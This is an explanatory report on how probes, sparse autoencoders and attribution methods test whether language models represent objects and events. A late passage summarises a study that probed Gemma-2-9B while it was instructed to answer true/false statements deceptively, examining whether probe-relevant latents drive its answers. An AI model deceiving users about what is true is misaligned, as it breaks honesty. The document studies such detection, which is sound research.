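# What probing and feature-attribution methods reveal about object and event representations in language models

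## What counts as representing an object or an event?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. Researchers record the numbers it computes while making a prediction, and they often report that these numbers represent a person, a city, a dog or a robbery. In these reports, "represent" can mean anything from carrying a statistical trace that an outside program can detect to holding a lasting record of one particular individual, where the model's answers depend on that record.

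### Inside a language model

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (Qwen3-32B, an open model, has 64). Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from earlier positions to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. The vector at one position and one layer is an activation. A layer adds its output to the vector it received, and the running total at a position is the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) proposed viewing this stream as a communication channel that earlier layers write to and later layers read from.

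The activation at the word "dog" depends on all the text before it, unlike a static word embedding, which gives each word the same vector in every context.

Much of the research assumes that an activation is a sum of features, each a direction that carries one property. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write this as

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

where each v is the direction for one feature and each a is its strength, usually zero. If the directions are nearly perpendicular and few features are active at once, the inner product of x with a direction gives back roughly the strength of that feature. Probes (small classifiers that predict a property from activations) and sparse autoencoders (networks that rebuild an activation from a few entries in a large dictionary) are two ways of looking for such directions. Both need access to the activations,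 which outsiders have only for models whose developers publish the weights. For closed models they mostly have the output.

### A category, an individual and a state

Suppose a story begins, "A dog bit Alice. Then it fell asleep." The category is dog, which covers every dog. The individual is the dog that bit Alice. Its present state is asleep, which may change in the next sentence.

Evidence for one of these kinds of representation is weak evidence for the others. A feature that is active at every mention of a dog may show that the model represents the category, or perhaps only the word. But if a story has two dogs, the feature is equally active for both, so it doesn't distinguish them. A probe that decodes "asleep" from an activation detects a state but doesn't identify who is asleep.

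In linguistics, a discourse entity is an individual that a text has made available for later reference. A noun phrase does not always introduce one. Schuster and Linzen (2022), in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, contrast "Arthur owns a dog" with "Arthur doesn't own a dog". Both contain "a dog", but a speaker can go on with "it follows him everywhere he goes" only after the first. "Sue managed to write a book" and "Sue failed to write a book" differ in the same way. A negated sentence can still introduce an entity if the speaker has a specific one in mind, as in "Mary didn't find a mistake. It was in the footnote". Many theories of how people keep track of entities suppose that a reader keeps a mental file for each one and adds to it as the text goes on.

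Representing an object differs from recognising a name. Named-entity recognition identifies phrases that refer to known individuals of some class, such as people or places. *LIEDER* (2024), a test of language models, also covers entities that a text introduces for the first time, so it must account for whether a noun phrase implies that something exists, whether there is one or several, and whether it is new.

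Schuster and Linzen tested GPT-2 and GPT-3, both long superseded, using only their output. They compared the probability the models assigned to "and it was the best thing at the picnic" after "Michael baked a cake" and after "Michael didn't bake a cake", relative to a neutral continuation that fits both. The models got nearly every item right for negation, "wants to", and "managed" versus "failed", but were at about chance for "know" versus "doubt". However, a model could do well on the negated sentences by learning that clauses with "didn't" are seldom followed by an "it" that refers to anything. Schuster and Linzen therefore put two nouns in one context, as in "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat", and the models' behaviour was not systematic. The same confound still applies to studies of activations, since a feature that responds to "didn't" or to a name can appear to track an entity.

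An object's state can change over time. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) describes entity tracking as maintaining and updating representations of the states, locations and relations of the things a narrative refers to. Updating a state presupposes that the object remains the same object while its state changes. When the dog wakes up, "awake" has to replace "asleep" for that dog and no other.

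### The same distinctions for events

The verb gives an event's category, such as biting, crossing or waking. A particular event also has its own participants and duration. When the dog bites Alice, the dog is the agent (the one that does it) and Alice is the patient (the one affected). A bite is over almost at once, while crossing a road takes longer and has a natural end point, so "Alice was crossing the road when the bus came" leaves open whether she reached the other side.

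*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) gives the example "Robert woke up", from which a reader infers that there is a person, Robert, and that he completed an action of awaking. Later words can refer back to events, much as they can to entities ("The dog bit Alice. It happened in the park"), and negation can indicate that an event did not happen. A feature for the category of biting might well be active for "the dog bit Alice", "Alice bit the dog" and "the dog has never bitten anyone". It would then represent a kind of event without specifying who bit whom or whether anyone was bitten.

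### Red squares and blue circles

Imagine one scene with a red square and a blue circle, and another with a blue square and a red circle. People see two different scenes, and not, as Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, put it, "a soup of reddish blue circular squareness". Now suppose a model has one vector for each of the four properties and represents a scene by adding them up:

Scene 1: (red + square) + (blue + circle)

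Scene 2: (blue + square) + (red + circle)

Addition ignores order and grouping, so the two totals are the same vector, and no probe, however powerful, can tell the scenes apart from it. The sum loses binding, the link between a property and the thing that has it.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, distinguish a feature code, which lists the properties present in a scene, from an object code, which lists the combinations of properties present.

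| | Red square, blue circle | Blue square, red circle |
|---|---|---|
| Feature code (red, blue, square, circle) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Object code (red square, blue circle, blue square, red circle) | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

The object code determines the feature code, but not the reverse. If the two scenes are equally likely, the object code holds one bit of information and the feature code none, and the plain sum above loses that bit. Huang and colleagues measure binding as the information a representation carries about the object code beyond what the feature code supplies. They tested only image models. In scenes with several objects, the single vector that summarises a picture held less than half of the binding information, while the vectors for all the patches together held almost all of it. A negative result from one vector may therefore mean only that the information is in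 other vectors.

One solution is to give each combination of properties, such as "red square", its own unit. *Distributed Representations*, an informal note by Olah (2023), compares this code with one that has some units for colours and others for shapes. The second code is compositional because it represents a red square with units that it also uses for red circles and blue squares. A "red square" unit that shares nothing with the "red circle" unit is a non-compositional feature.

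The non-compositional code, which has a unit for each combination of colour and shape, distinguishes the two scenes because different units are active in each. But it would need ten thousand units to cover a hundred colours and a hundred shapes, while the compositional code would need two hundred, and it has no unit for a combination that never appeared in training. The compositional code, which has separate units for colours and shapes, can represent new combinations, but it can't distinguish the two scenes unless something else ties each colour to its shape. Olah also warns that a linear probe can predict "red" perfectly well from the non-compositional code by adding up all the units for red things, even though that code has no feature for red.

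Work on CLIP shows that the two kinds of code are hard to tell apart from outside. CLIP, which is related to language models but is not one, turns images and captions into vectors that can be compared with each other. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found that CLIP's vector for a scene with two objects is close to the sum of one vector per object. For captions, such sums accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance. The researchers conclude that CLIP in effect memorises combinations, despite this apparently compositional structure, because they could not capture the step from colour and shape to the object's vector with a simple network. Small models that they trained from scratch, on data covering enough combinations, did learn a reusable rule, in which colour and shape multiply instead of adding. Multiplying preserves which colour goes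 with which shape, because red × square + blue × circle differs from blue × square + red × circle.

Events pose the same difficulty. Wattenberg and Viégas compare a duck perched on a capybara with a capybara perched on a duck. If the model represents each scene by adding a duck vector to a capybara vector, the two representations are identical. One remedy they discuss is to multiply each vector by a matrix for its role before adding, with A for the animal on top and B for the one underneath. Then A·duck + B·capybara differs from A·capybara + B·duck. But "duck" now has two directions, and a search for features may list them as two unrelated findings. Wattenberg and Viégas leave open whether real networks work this way.

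### Four marks of a stable entity representation

Researchers have no agreed test for when a model represents an entity rather than a word or a fixed bundle of properties. The four criteria below for weighing the evidence are this report's own, and a researcher could reasonably require fewer.

A stable representation *survives rewording*. If a story calls the same animal "Rex", "the dog" and "it", the activations at these places should share something that they do not share with mentions of other dogs. This relation between mentions is usually called coreference, and *DiscoTrack* (2025), a multilingual test of how models follow a discourse, treats "Mary" and "her" as one entity in this sense. A detector for the name "Rex" fails this test because it misses "the dog" and wrongly responds to a second Rex. The criterion is imprecise, though. Porada found that popular datasets define coreference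 inconsistently, so anyone who scores a model against one of them adopts its definition. For events, the simplest rewording is from "the dog bit Alice" to "Alice was bitten by the dog".

An object representation also distinguishes between cases where two entities swap properties. The text version of the red-square test is to distinguish "Alice is tall and Bob is short" from "Alice is short and Bob is tall". For events, the equivalent is to distinguish "the dog bit Alice" from "Alice bit the dog", where only the participants' roles change.

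A representation of an object *persists while the object's properties change*. The dog wakes up, moves to the garden and gets a new owner, and it is still the dog that bit Alice. A non-compositional feature for "brown dog asleep in the kitchen" could stay active when the text is reworded, and could even pass a test with swapped properties, but it would turn off once the dog woke. The information that persists may be spread over many positions, because attention lets the model use earlier tokens when processing later ones, so the model need not carry one unchanging vector forward. This makes good behaviour hard to interpret. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* reports that accuracy held up when made-up words or improbable objects replaced the usual ones, which is good evidence against mere word association but doesn't show what form the representation takes inside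 the model.

Finally, *the model uses it*, meaning that changing the representation changes the output in the way its supposed content predicts. Bogdan and Lindsey gave Qwen3-32B lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." and found that a probe could read a character's trait from the tokens about the next character, such as Alice's tallness from Bob's tokens. When they replaced the activations at Bob's tokens with those from a run in which Alice had a different trait, the model's answer on whether anyone in the list was tall hardly changed. The same replacement at Alice's tokens did change the answer. Yet information about the preceding character affected the answer to "Who came after Alice?". A model may therefore use a representation for one purpose but not another, so a null result on one question does not show that the representation is unused.

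What a state must do to count as a representation depends on what the term is being used for. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), seven researchers from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, acknowledge that no single concept may satisfy even all of them. They describe three levels. At the most permissive level, any internal state that carries information about a thing represents it, as a heart rate represents excitement. At a stricter level, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a format that later stages could read, and the typical evidence is a successful linear probe. At the strictest level, the state must affect what the system does. Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, which in their view serve different research projects.

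Philosophers who write about language models tend to define representation strictly. Yetman (2025) gives four conditions in *Representation in large language models*: the state carries information about a feature of the world or of the input, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. He holds that these conditions are jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether all are necessary. Harding's 2023 account, which Yetman discusses, requires that the state carry information and be used in a particular task, and also that it be able to misrepresent, or be wrong. Yetman rejects both the tie to a single task and the misrepresentation condition. A map of Toronto should help to explain trips between any two points in the city. A map that is right about the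 highways and wrong about everything else will still serve a driver who keeps to the highways.

None of these accounts mentions rewording or swapped properties, because they deal with representation in general. An activation could meet all of Yetman's conditions as a representation of "some dog or other is in this story" and still give the model no information about which dog bit Alice. Causal evidence alone will not settle which of these an activation represents. Baker and colleagues describe older work on frogs that identified the neurons behind catching prey. Frogs reportedly attack cardboard cutouts that look and move like worms just as they attack real worms, and researchers still argue over what those neurons represent.

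## How do probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution methods work?

Researchers use probes to test whether an activation carries a property they named in advance. Sparse autoencoders produce a list of candidate properties without requiring researchers to name them first. Attribution methods estimate how much a word or an activation contributed to an output.

### Linear probes

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the activation at a character's name carries the character's job, which may be doctor, lawyer or cook. She collects stories in which she knows the job, runs the model on each, and saves the activation h at the name in one layer. A linear probe then computes

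p = softmax(Wh + b)

W has one row for each job and b has one number for each, so Wh + b gives every job a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training adjusts W and b until the correct jobs get high probabilities, but leaves the language model unchanged. Each row of W is a direction in activation space, so the probe can do well only if the activations for different jobs differ along such directions. For a quantity such as a year of birth, researchers leave out the softmax and fit Wh + b to the numbers. A nonlinear probe replaces W with a small neural network.

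An activation has thousands of entries, so a probe can easily memorise its training examples. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on a test set not used in training. How they split the examples also matters. Bogdan and Lindsey, whose prompts each described eight characters, put all the activations from one prompt in the same set, because a probe might otherwise do well by recognising the story those characters share. Similarly, if the name "Rex" appears in both sets, the probe can learn that Rex is a dog without learning anything general about how the model represents dogs.

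### Control tasks

High accuracy on the test set can still come from what the probe has learned rather than from what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, with 45 possible tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also created a control task in which each word gets a random tag that it keeps in every sentence, so "dog" might always be an adverb. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

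| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real tags, but the large nonlinear one learns random tags nearly as well, and even the linear one memorises a good deal. A probe that learns random tags as well as real ones gives no evidence about what the model represents.

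*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks of this kind look little like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has one label, so the best strategy is to memorise a word list and guess the most common label for any word that isn't on it. Selectivity therefore depends partly on how easily a probe can recover the word itself from the activation. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), and they suggest that the first layer makes the identity of the word easier to read. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to describe the labels to someone who already has the activations. The count includes the probe, so a probe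 that has to memorise a long list scores poorly even if it makes no mistakes.

A control based on word identity is useful for work on entities, where the worry is often that a probe uses only the name. Other shortcuts need other controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an activation from a chain of written reasoning will rescue another run when copied into it. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the true labels among activations at the same position. The real probes had a higher AUROC (the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure) than the shuffled ones in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and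 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A further baseline trains the same probe on static word embeddings to test whether context matters.

*Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) sets out when a comparison with altered labels is fair, using a small model trained on programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training text showed the grid before and after each program, but never in between, and Jin and Rinard trained a probe to read the intermediate grids from the model's activations. They then kept the same model and relabeled the programs as if the commands had different meanings. The comparison is fair only if the altered labels are at least as easy to read as the true ones, both from a model that has learned the rules behind the labels and from one that has learned the other rules. If the probe still does better on the true labels, some of its success must come from the model. Jin and Rinard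 conclude that their model did represent the intermediate grids. However, the method requires a definite alternative set of rules, which is hard to specify for a natural language, where it is unclear, for example, how English would work if "dog" were not a noun.

A selective probe may also read a different property from the one it was trained to predict. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a probe for one can rely on the other. They recommend treating probes as a source of hypotheses. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is absent, because it may be there in a form that the probe can't read.

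Comparing probe accuracies for different properties can be misleading. In *Beyond Decodability* (2026), probes on a speech model recovered the speaker with 94.5 per cent balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent. This gap doesn't show that the speaker takes up more of the activation, because telling speakers apart may be the easier task.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs labelled examples, so it finds only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It trains on a large collection of activations from one place in the model. Its encoder turns an activation h into a list z, with one value for each unit, or latent, in its dictionary, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximate activation ĥ:

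z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent, so ĥ is a sum of the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its value, plus a constant. The list z is usually several times longer than h, but nearly all its entries are zero for any one activation. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

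The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The other term penalises the sum of the latent values, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Penalising the number of active latents would be more direct, but Barez and colleagues explain that almost any small adjustment leaves that number unchanged, so it can't guide training. Developers also fix the length of every decoder column at one. Otherwise the network could lower the penalty by shrinking all the latent values and lengthening the columns, without turning any latents off.

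The penalty makes the latent values too small. Suppose one feature is present with strength 5 and its latent has exactly the right direction. The loss is then (5 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 2, the latent takes the value 4, and the latent for a feature with strength below 1 takes the value 0. A TopK autoencoder avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest values. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each latent and leaves values above it unchanged.

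To check whether the reconstruction preserves what the model needs, researchers put ĥ in place of h, let the model carry on, and measure how much worse it predicts text:

loss recovered = (L_removed − L_rebuilt) / (L_removed − L_original)

L is the model's prediction loss with the activation removed, replaced by its reconstruction, or left unchanged. A result of 1 means that the model predicts as well with the reconstruction as with the original activation, and 0 means that the reconstruction is no better than removing the activation. Any list of latents also omits the information that the reconstruction misses.

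The autoencoder produces numbered latents without names. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way of naming them. A researcher collects texts on which a latent has a high or a low value, gives both sets to a language model, and asks what the high-valued texts have in common. To score the answer, the researcher has a language model mark which of a set of other texts contain the proposed concept, then measures how well these marks agree with the latent's values.

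Peng and colleagues list a latent labeled "a person named Katie or Kathryn", from a dictionary trained on speeches in Congress. Going by its label, this latent responds to a name, whoever has it. Another latent, from a general text corpus, is labeled "Byzantine Empire". It activates on a text about the Blues and Greens in Constantinople that doesn't contain the empire's name, and on French and Spanish texts that mention the eastern empire. This is better evidence that a latent represents one particular thing, but we can't tell from a few selected texts how often it activates elsewhere or fails to activate when it should.

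A latent's label can be wrong if the texts used to test it fit other labels too. Suppose a latent responds to the name "Rex", but the texts where it has high values are all about a dog called Rex, and the texts where it has low values contain no animals. "Dog" and "Rex" then fit equally well, and both would get a high score. To separate them, the researcher needs texts about dogs with other names and about a king or a dinosaur called Rex. Defects in the dictionary can also make a label misleading. For example, a general latent may fail to activate on texts that match its label because a more specific latent activates instead.

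Sparse autoencoders have done poorly at finding concepts that researchers specify in advance. Peng and colleagues review a comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on the autoencoder's latents did not outperform classifiers trained directly on the activations of Gemma-2-9B. In a test by Wu and colleagues with 500 concepts, simple logistic regression and plain prompting both did better than the autoencoder. Peng and colleagues do not find this surprising, because a reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation. They argue that autoencoders are useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to specify, and add that results on known concepts have been improving. When studying entities, a probe is therefore usually better for testing whether the model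 represents a particular fact, such as that Rex is a dog, and an autoencoder is usually better for discovering what else the model represents about Rex.

### Crediting words and crediting activations

Attribution works backwards from a model's output, which the researcher summarises as a number M. For the prompt "The dog bit Alice. The animal that bit her was a", M might be the model's raw score for "dog" minus its score for "cat".

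Input attribution divides the credit for M among the words of the prompt. The simplest gradient method calculates how fast M would change if the vector for each word changed slightly. "Dog" could get most of the credit because the model identified who did the biting, or because it repeated the only animal in the text. Internal attribution can help distinguish such explanations because it credits an activation, a part of the model or a latent instead of a word. Neither kind of attribution is reliable by itself. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which different methods disagreed substantially about the same prediction, and others in which some methods gave explanations that were insensitive to the model's parameters.

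Activation patching is an experiment on the model. To test one activation in the sentence about the dog, a researcher

1. runs the model on the dog sentence and records M;
2. runs it on a matching sentence about a cat and saves the activation at the same layer and position;
3. runs the dog sentence again with the saved activation in place of the original, and lets every later step proceed as usual;
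4. calculates effect = M(patched) − M(original).

If M falls sharply, the output depends on something in that activation that differs between dog and cat. The replacement can also be zero or the activation's average over many texts. To compare effects across prompts, researchers often divide the change in M by the difference between the two unpatched runs, M(cat sentence) − M(dog sentence). A ratio of 1 means that patching this activation changed M as much as changing the whole sentence did. The ratio can go below 0 or above 1, and it becomes useless when the two runs hardly differ.

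Patching can also target the one direction that a probe has found. If w is the probe's direction and h′ is the saved activation, the patched activation is

h + (w·h′ − w·h) w / ‖w‖²

This swaps the part of h that lies along w and leaves the rest unchanged. Setting w·h′ to zero erases that part, a procedure called amnesic probing.

Copying a whole activation from one story to another can transfer more information than intended. Bogdan and Lindsey tested whether Qwen3-32B detects that two neighbouring characters have opposite traits by comparing the current character's trait with its record of the preceding character's. An activation copied from a story with such a conflict might already have contained the result of that comparison. They instead used steering, which adds a chosen direction to an activation. They subtracted the average direction for the preceding character's actual trait and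 added the one for the opposite of the current character's trait. When they did this at the input to the feed-forward layers, the model became more likely to report a conflict. They had to scale the vectors down to a tenth of their original size because stronger steering seemed to destroy the record of the current character's own trait.

Patching takes a separate run for every activation it tests. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from gradients:

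estimated effect = (∂M/∂h) · (h′ − h)

The estimate needs one run on each sentence and one backward pass to calculate the gradients, however many activations there are. The formula treats M as a straight line between h and h′, so the estimate is wrong to the extent that M curves or levels off between them. The same formula works for a latent, with its value z in place of h.

Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, deals with this by taking the gradient all along the straight line between a reference point h′ and the actual h. The credit for entry i is

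(hᵢ − h′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂hᵢ (h′ + t(h − h′)) dt

The integral is the average gradient along the straight path from h′ to h, which researchers approximate by averaging over a limited number of points. The credits for all the entries add up to M(h) − M(h′), the total change in M, but each entry's share depends on the reference point h′ and on the choice of a straight path.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how latents at different layers influence one another as the model produces an output. Barez and colleagues describe Circuit Tracer, a method by Ameisen and colleagues that replaces the model's feed-forward blocks with cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a block's output from the block's input. In the cross-layer version, a latent can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later layer.

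For one prompt, the method then calculates the direct contribution of each active latent s to each later latent t. It starts from the vector that s writes into the residual stream, follows that vector through the attention layers to the place where t reads, and takes the inner product with the direction that t reads:

contribution of s to t = z_s × Σ (r_t · J w_s)

Here z_s is the value of s, w_s is the vector that s writes at a given layer, r_t is the direction that t reads, and J describes how a small change where s writes affects the activation where t reads. The sum runs over the layers that s writes to before t reads. The method holds fixed the attention patterns and the scaling factors that normalise each activation, and it blocks routes through other latents. The remaining effect of s on t is linear, so the contribution to the input of t is exact in the replacement model.

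However, the graph is built with the model's attention patterns held fixed. It can show how information about the dog reached the answer, but not why the model attended to the dog rather than to Alice, which is much of what researchers studying entities need to know. The transcoders also only approximate the blocks they replace, and a graph may need heavy pruning to be readable. Researchers therefore have to test the important links by intervening on the original model.

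### A model with two numbers

A toy example shows how these methods can disagree. A story says "Alice is tall. Bob is tall." Suppose that the activation at the end of Bob's sentence has only two entries, h = (a, b). The entry a is 1 if the current character is tall and −1 if not, and b is a copy of the same information about the previous character. The model's score for "yes" to the question "Is Bob tall?" is

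y = ReLU(3a − 1)

In this story h = (1, 1), so y = 2.

A linear probe with direction (0, 1) reads Alice's trait from b without error. It would also pass a control task easily, because with only four possible activations it couldn't memorise random labels for hundreds of names. A sparse autoencoder could have a latent with direction (0, 1), which would be active after every tall character and could accurately be labelled "the previous character is tall". But b doesn't appear in the formula for y, so y is still 2 if a researcher patches b from 1 to −1.

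The entry a does affect y, but the gradient gets the size wrong:

| Patch | y before | y after | Actual change | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b from 1 to −1, with a = 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| a from 1 to −1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −6 |
| a from −1 to 1 | 0 | 2 | +2 | 0 |

At a = 1 the gradient is 3. Moving a to −1 changes it by −2, so the estimated change in y is −6. That is the correct change in 3a − 1, which falls from 2 to −4, but ReLU sets negative values to zero, so y falls only by 2. In the other direction, the gradient at a = −1 is zero, so the estimate is zero even though y rises by 2. Integrated gradients give the correct change by averaging the gradient along the path. From −1 to 1, the gradient is 0 for the first two thirds of the path and 3 for the last third, so it averages 1. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 2.

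"Decodable", "active" and "used" mean different things. Alice's trait is decodable from b because a probe can read it there. The latent for the trait is active because its value is above zero. Even so, b is not used to calculate y, and someone without the formula could discover that only through an intervention. Another output of the same model might still depend on b. Similarly, Bogdan and Lindsey found that Qwen3-32B uses its record of the preceding character for some questions and not for others.

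A patch that has no effect is not conclusive either. Suppose the output is y = max(a, b), and a and b are both 1. Patching either one to −1 leaves y at 1, because the other is still 1. Patching both lowers y to −1. Real models often have such redundant routes, which is why Barez and colleagues caution that unchanged behaviour after an erasure doesn't prove that the model didn't use the information.

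*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the latents a probe relies on also affect the model's answers. The probe predicts whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, which was instructed to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation h using latents with values zᵢ and directions dᵢ, so the score of a probe with weights w is roughly the sum of each latent's contribution, zᵢ(w·dᵢ). Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents by the size of w·dᵢ, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 11 to 14 per cent of the top latents were on both lists. Removing these shared latents flipped 13 to 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing latents that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent.

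The contrast was weaker when they ranked the latents on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, with the shared latents flipping 12.2 per cent of answers and the probe's own flipping 8.5 per cent. The selection method also partly produces the contrast, since the shared latents had to score well on sensitivity. This is a small study of one probe in one model. Its more useful result may be that latents chosen for both their direction and their activity flipped 17.6 per cent of answers, while those chosen by direction alone flipped 6.1 per cent. A latent can point the same way as the probe and still contribute nothing because it is rarely active.

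A probe can decode information about events that the model doesn't use, which matters for claims that a model plans ahead. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) therefore measures separately how well a probe can decode future events in a story and how steering changes the events that the model goes on to write. Information about a later event may reflect anticipation, or it may be present because it helps predict the current word. If a character puts on a mask outside a bank, a probe may well predict a robbery from the activation at "mask", whether or not the model has planned one.

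## Do models hold object categories or only the associations of names?

Words for similar things occur near similar words. "Beagle" and "poodle" both appear in texts about leashes and vets, and a text that mentions Dallas often mentions Texas. A program that only counted which words occur together could therefore sort many names by kind and by place. So when "animal" or "Texas" can be decoded from a model's activations with a probe, the activations may represent a category that the model applies to things, or only the associations of a name.

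### Categories in word pairs

"Animal" is a hypernym (a more general term) of "dog", and "beagle" is a hyponym (a more specific one). In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) tested whether probes can read these two relations, along with synonymy and antonymy, from the activations of Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They took 1,000 word pairs for each relation from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and added 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put each pair into three plain sentences, such as "The word dog relates to animal", and averaged the activations over all the tokens. A linear probe then chose among the five labels. No word appeared in both the training and the test pairs, so the probe couldn't rely on memorising that "animal" is usually the general term.

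At the best layer of Llama, the probe identified 75 per cent of the hypernyms and 84 per cent of the hyponyms, compared with 54 and 58 per cent in Pythia. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Antonyms were the easiest to identify in all three models, reaching 98 per cent in Llama. This is some evidence against pure association, because "happy" and "sad" occur in much the same contexts and should look like synonyms if the models held only associations. But English forms many antonyms with a prefix, as in "happy" and "unhappy", and a probe may be able to use the prefix to identify them.

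Diera and Scherp tested whether the activations carry the direction of a relation by reversing the words in each pair, which turns a hypernym into a hyponym and vice versa. A probe that ignored word order would give the same answers as before, and so would be wrong about nearly every pair it had got right. In Llama, accuracy fell from 88 to 81 per cent on the hypernym pairs and from 89 to 65 per cent on the hyponym pairs. The activations therefore carry the direction, though unevenly.

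They then looked for the sparse autoencoder latents behind each relation. They trained a probe on the latents and picked those with the largest probe weights (256 out of 32,768 for Llama). They either set these latents to zero in sentences with the relation or injected them into sentences with unrelated words. The table gives the results for Llama. The margin is the probe's score for the correct relation minus its score for the next best one, in standardised units.

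| Relation | Best accuracy of the ordinary probe (%) | Unrelated pairs switched to the relation by injection (%) | Pairs lost by zeroing (%) | Change in margin from zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 98 | 79 | 62 | −0.49 |
| Hyponym | 84 | 75 | 41 | −0.94 |
| Hypernym | 75 | 69 | 35 | −0.18 |
| Synonym | 74 | 66 | 24 | −0.35 |

Diera and Scherp conclude that Llama encodes hypernymy redundantly across many latents, which makes it easy to add and hard to remove, while hyponymy depends on a small set of them. The margins support this, but the difference in lost pairs is small (35 against 41 per cent), and the probe probably identified fewer hypernyms correctly before the intervention. The same interventions had almost no effect in GPT-2 and unstable effects in Pythia.

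All these interventions changed the probe's answer. Diera and Scherp make no claim about the model's output, so their results don't show that Llama uses these latents when it reasons about dogs. Their sentences also don't refer to any particular dog. At most, the probes show that the model represents "dog" as a specific term and "animal" as a general one. A model could represent this about the words without applying the category to an animal in a story.

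### Recognising a name

A category covers many things, while a name like "LeBron James" usually refers to one. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to find latents that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a named entity. They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs, and prompted Gemma 2 models to complete facts about them, such as who directed *12 Angry Men*. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

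For each latent they computed a separation score at the last token of the name:

s = (share of known entities on which it is active) − (share of unknown entities on which it is active)

A score of 1 means the latent is active on every known entity and on no unknown one. They calculated the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and chose the latent with the highest minimum score across the four types, so that it had to work for all of them. They found the unknown-entity latent by reversing the subtraction. The known-entity latent was active on "Michael Jordan", "San Francisco" and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-entity latent on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

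These latents affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity direction to the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. When they added the known-entity direction, it refused slightly less often than without steering, and it made up a date of birth for Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The added vectors were about twice as long as the activation, so the experiment doesn't show how much the latents matter at their ordinary strength. As stronger evidence, the model refused far less often after they altered its weights so that no part of it could write in the unknown-entity direction. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

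The known-entity latent marks an entity as familiar but doesn't identify it. It is active for both LeBron James and San Francisco, so it doesn't distinguish a basketball player from a city. Ferrando and colleagues selected it because it doesn't depend on such differences. At least two famous people are called Michael Jordan, a basketball player and a computer scientist, and a latent that marks the name as familiar doesn't show which of them a text is about. The latent seems instead to help control whether the model retrieves facts about an entity. Steering with the unknown-entity direction reduced attention to the name in later parts of the model, including in the attention heads that normally copy facts about the entity to the end of the prompt.

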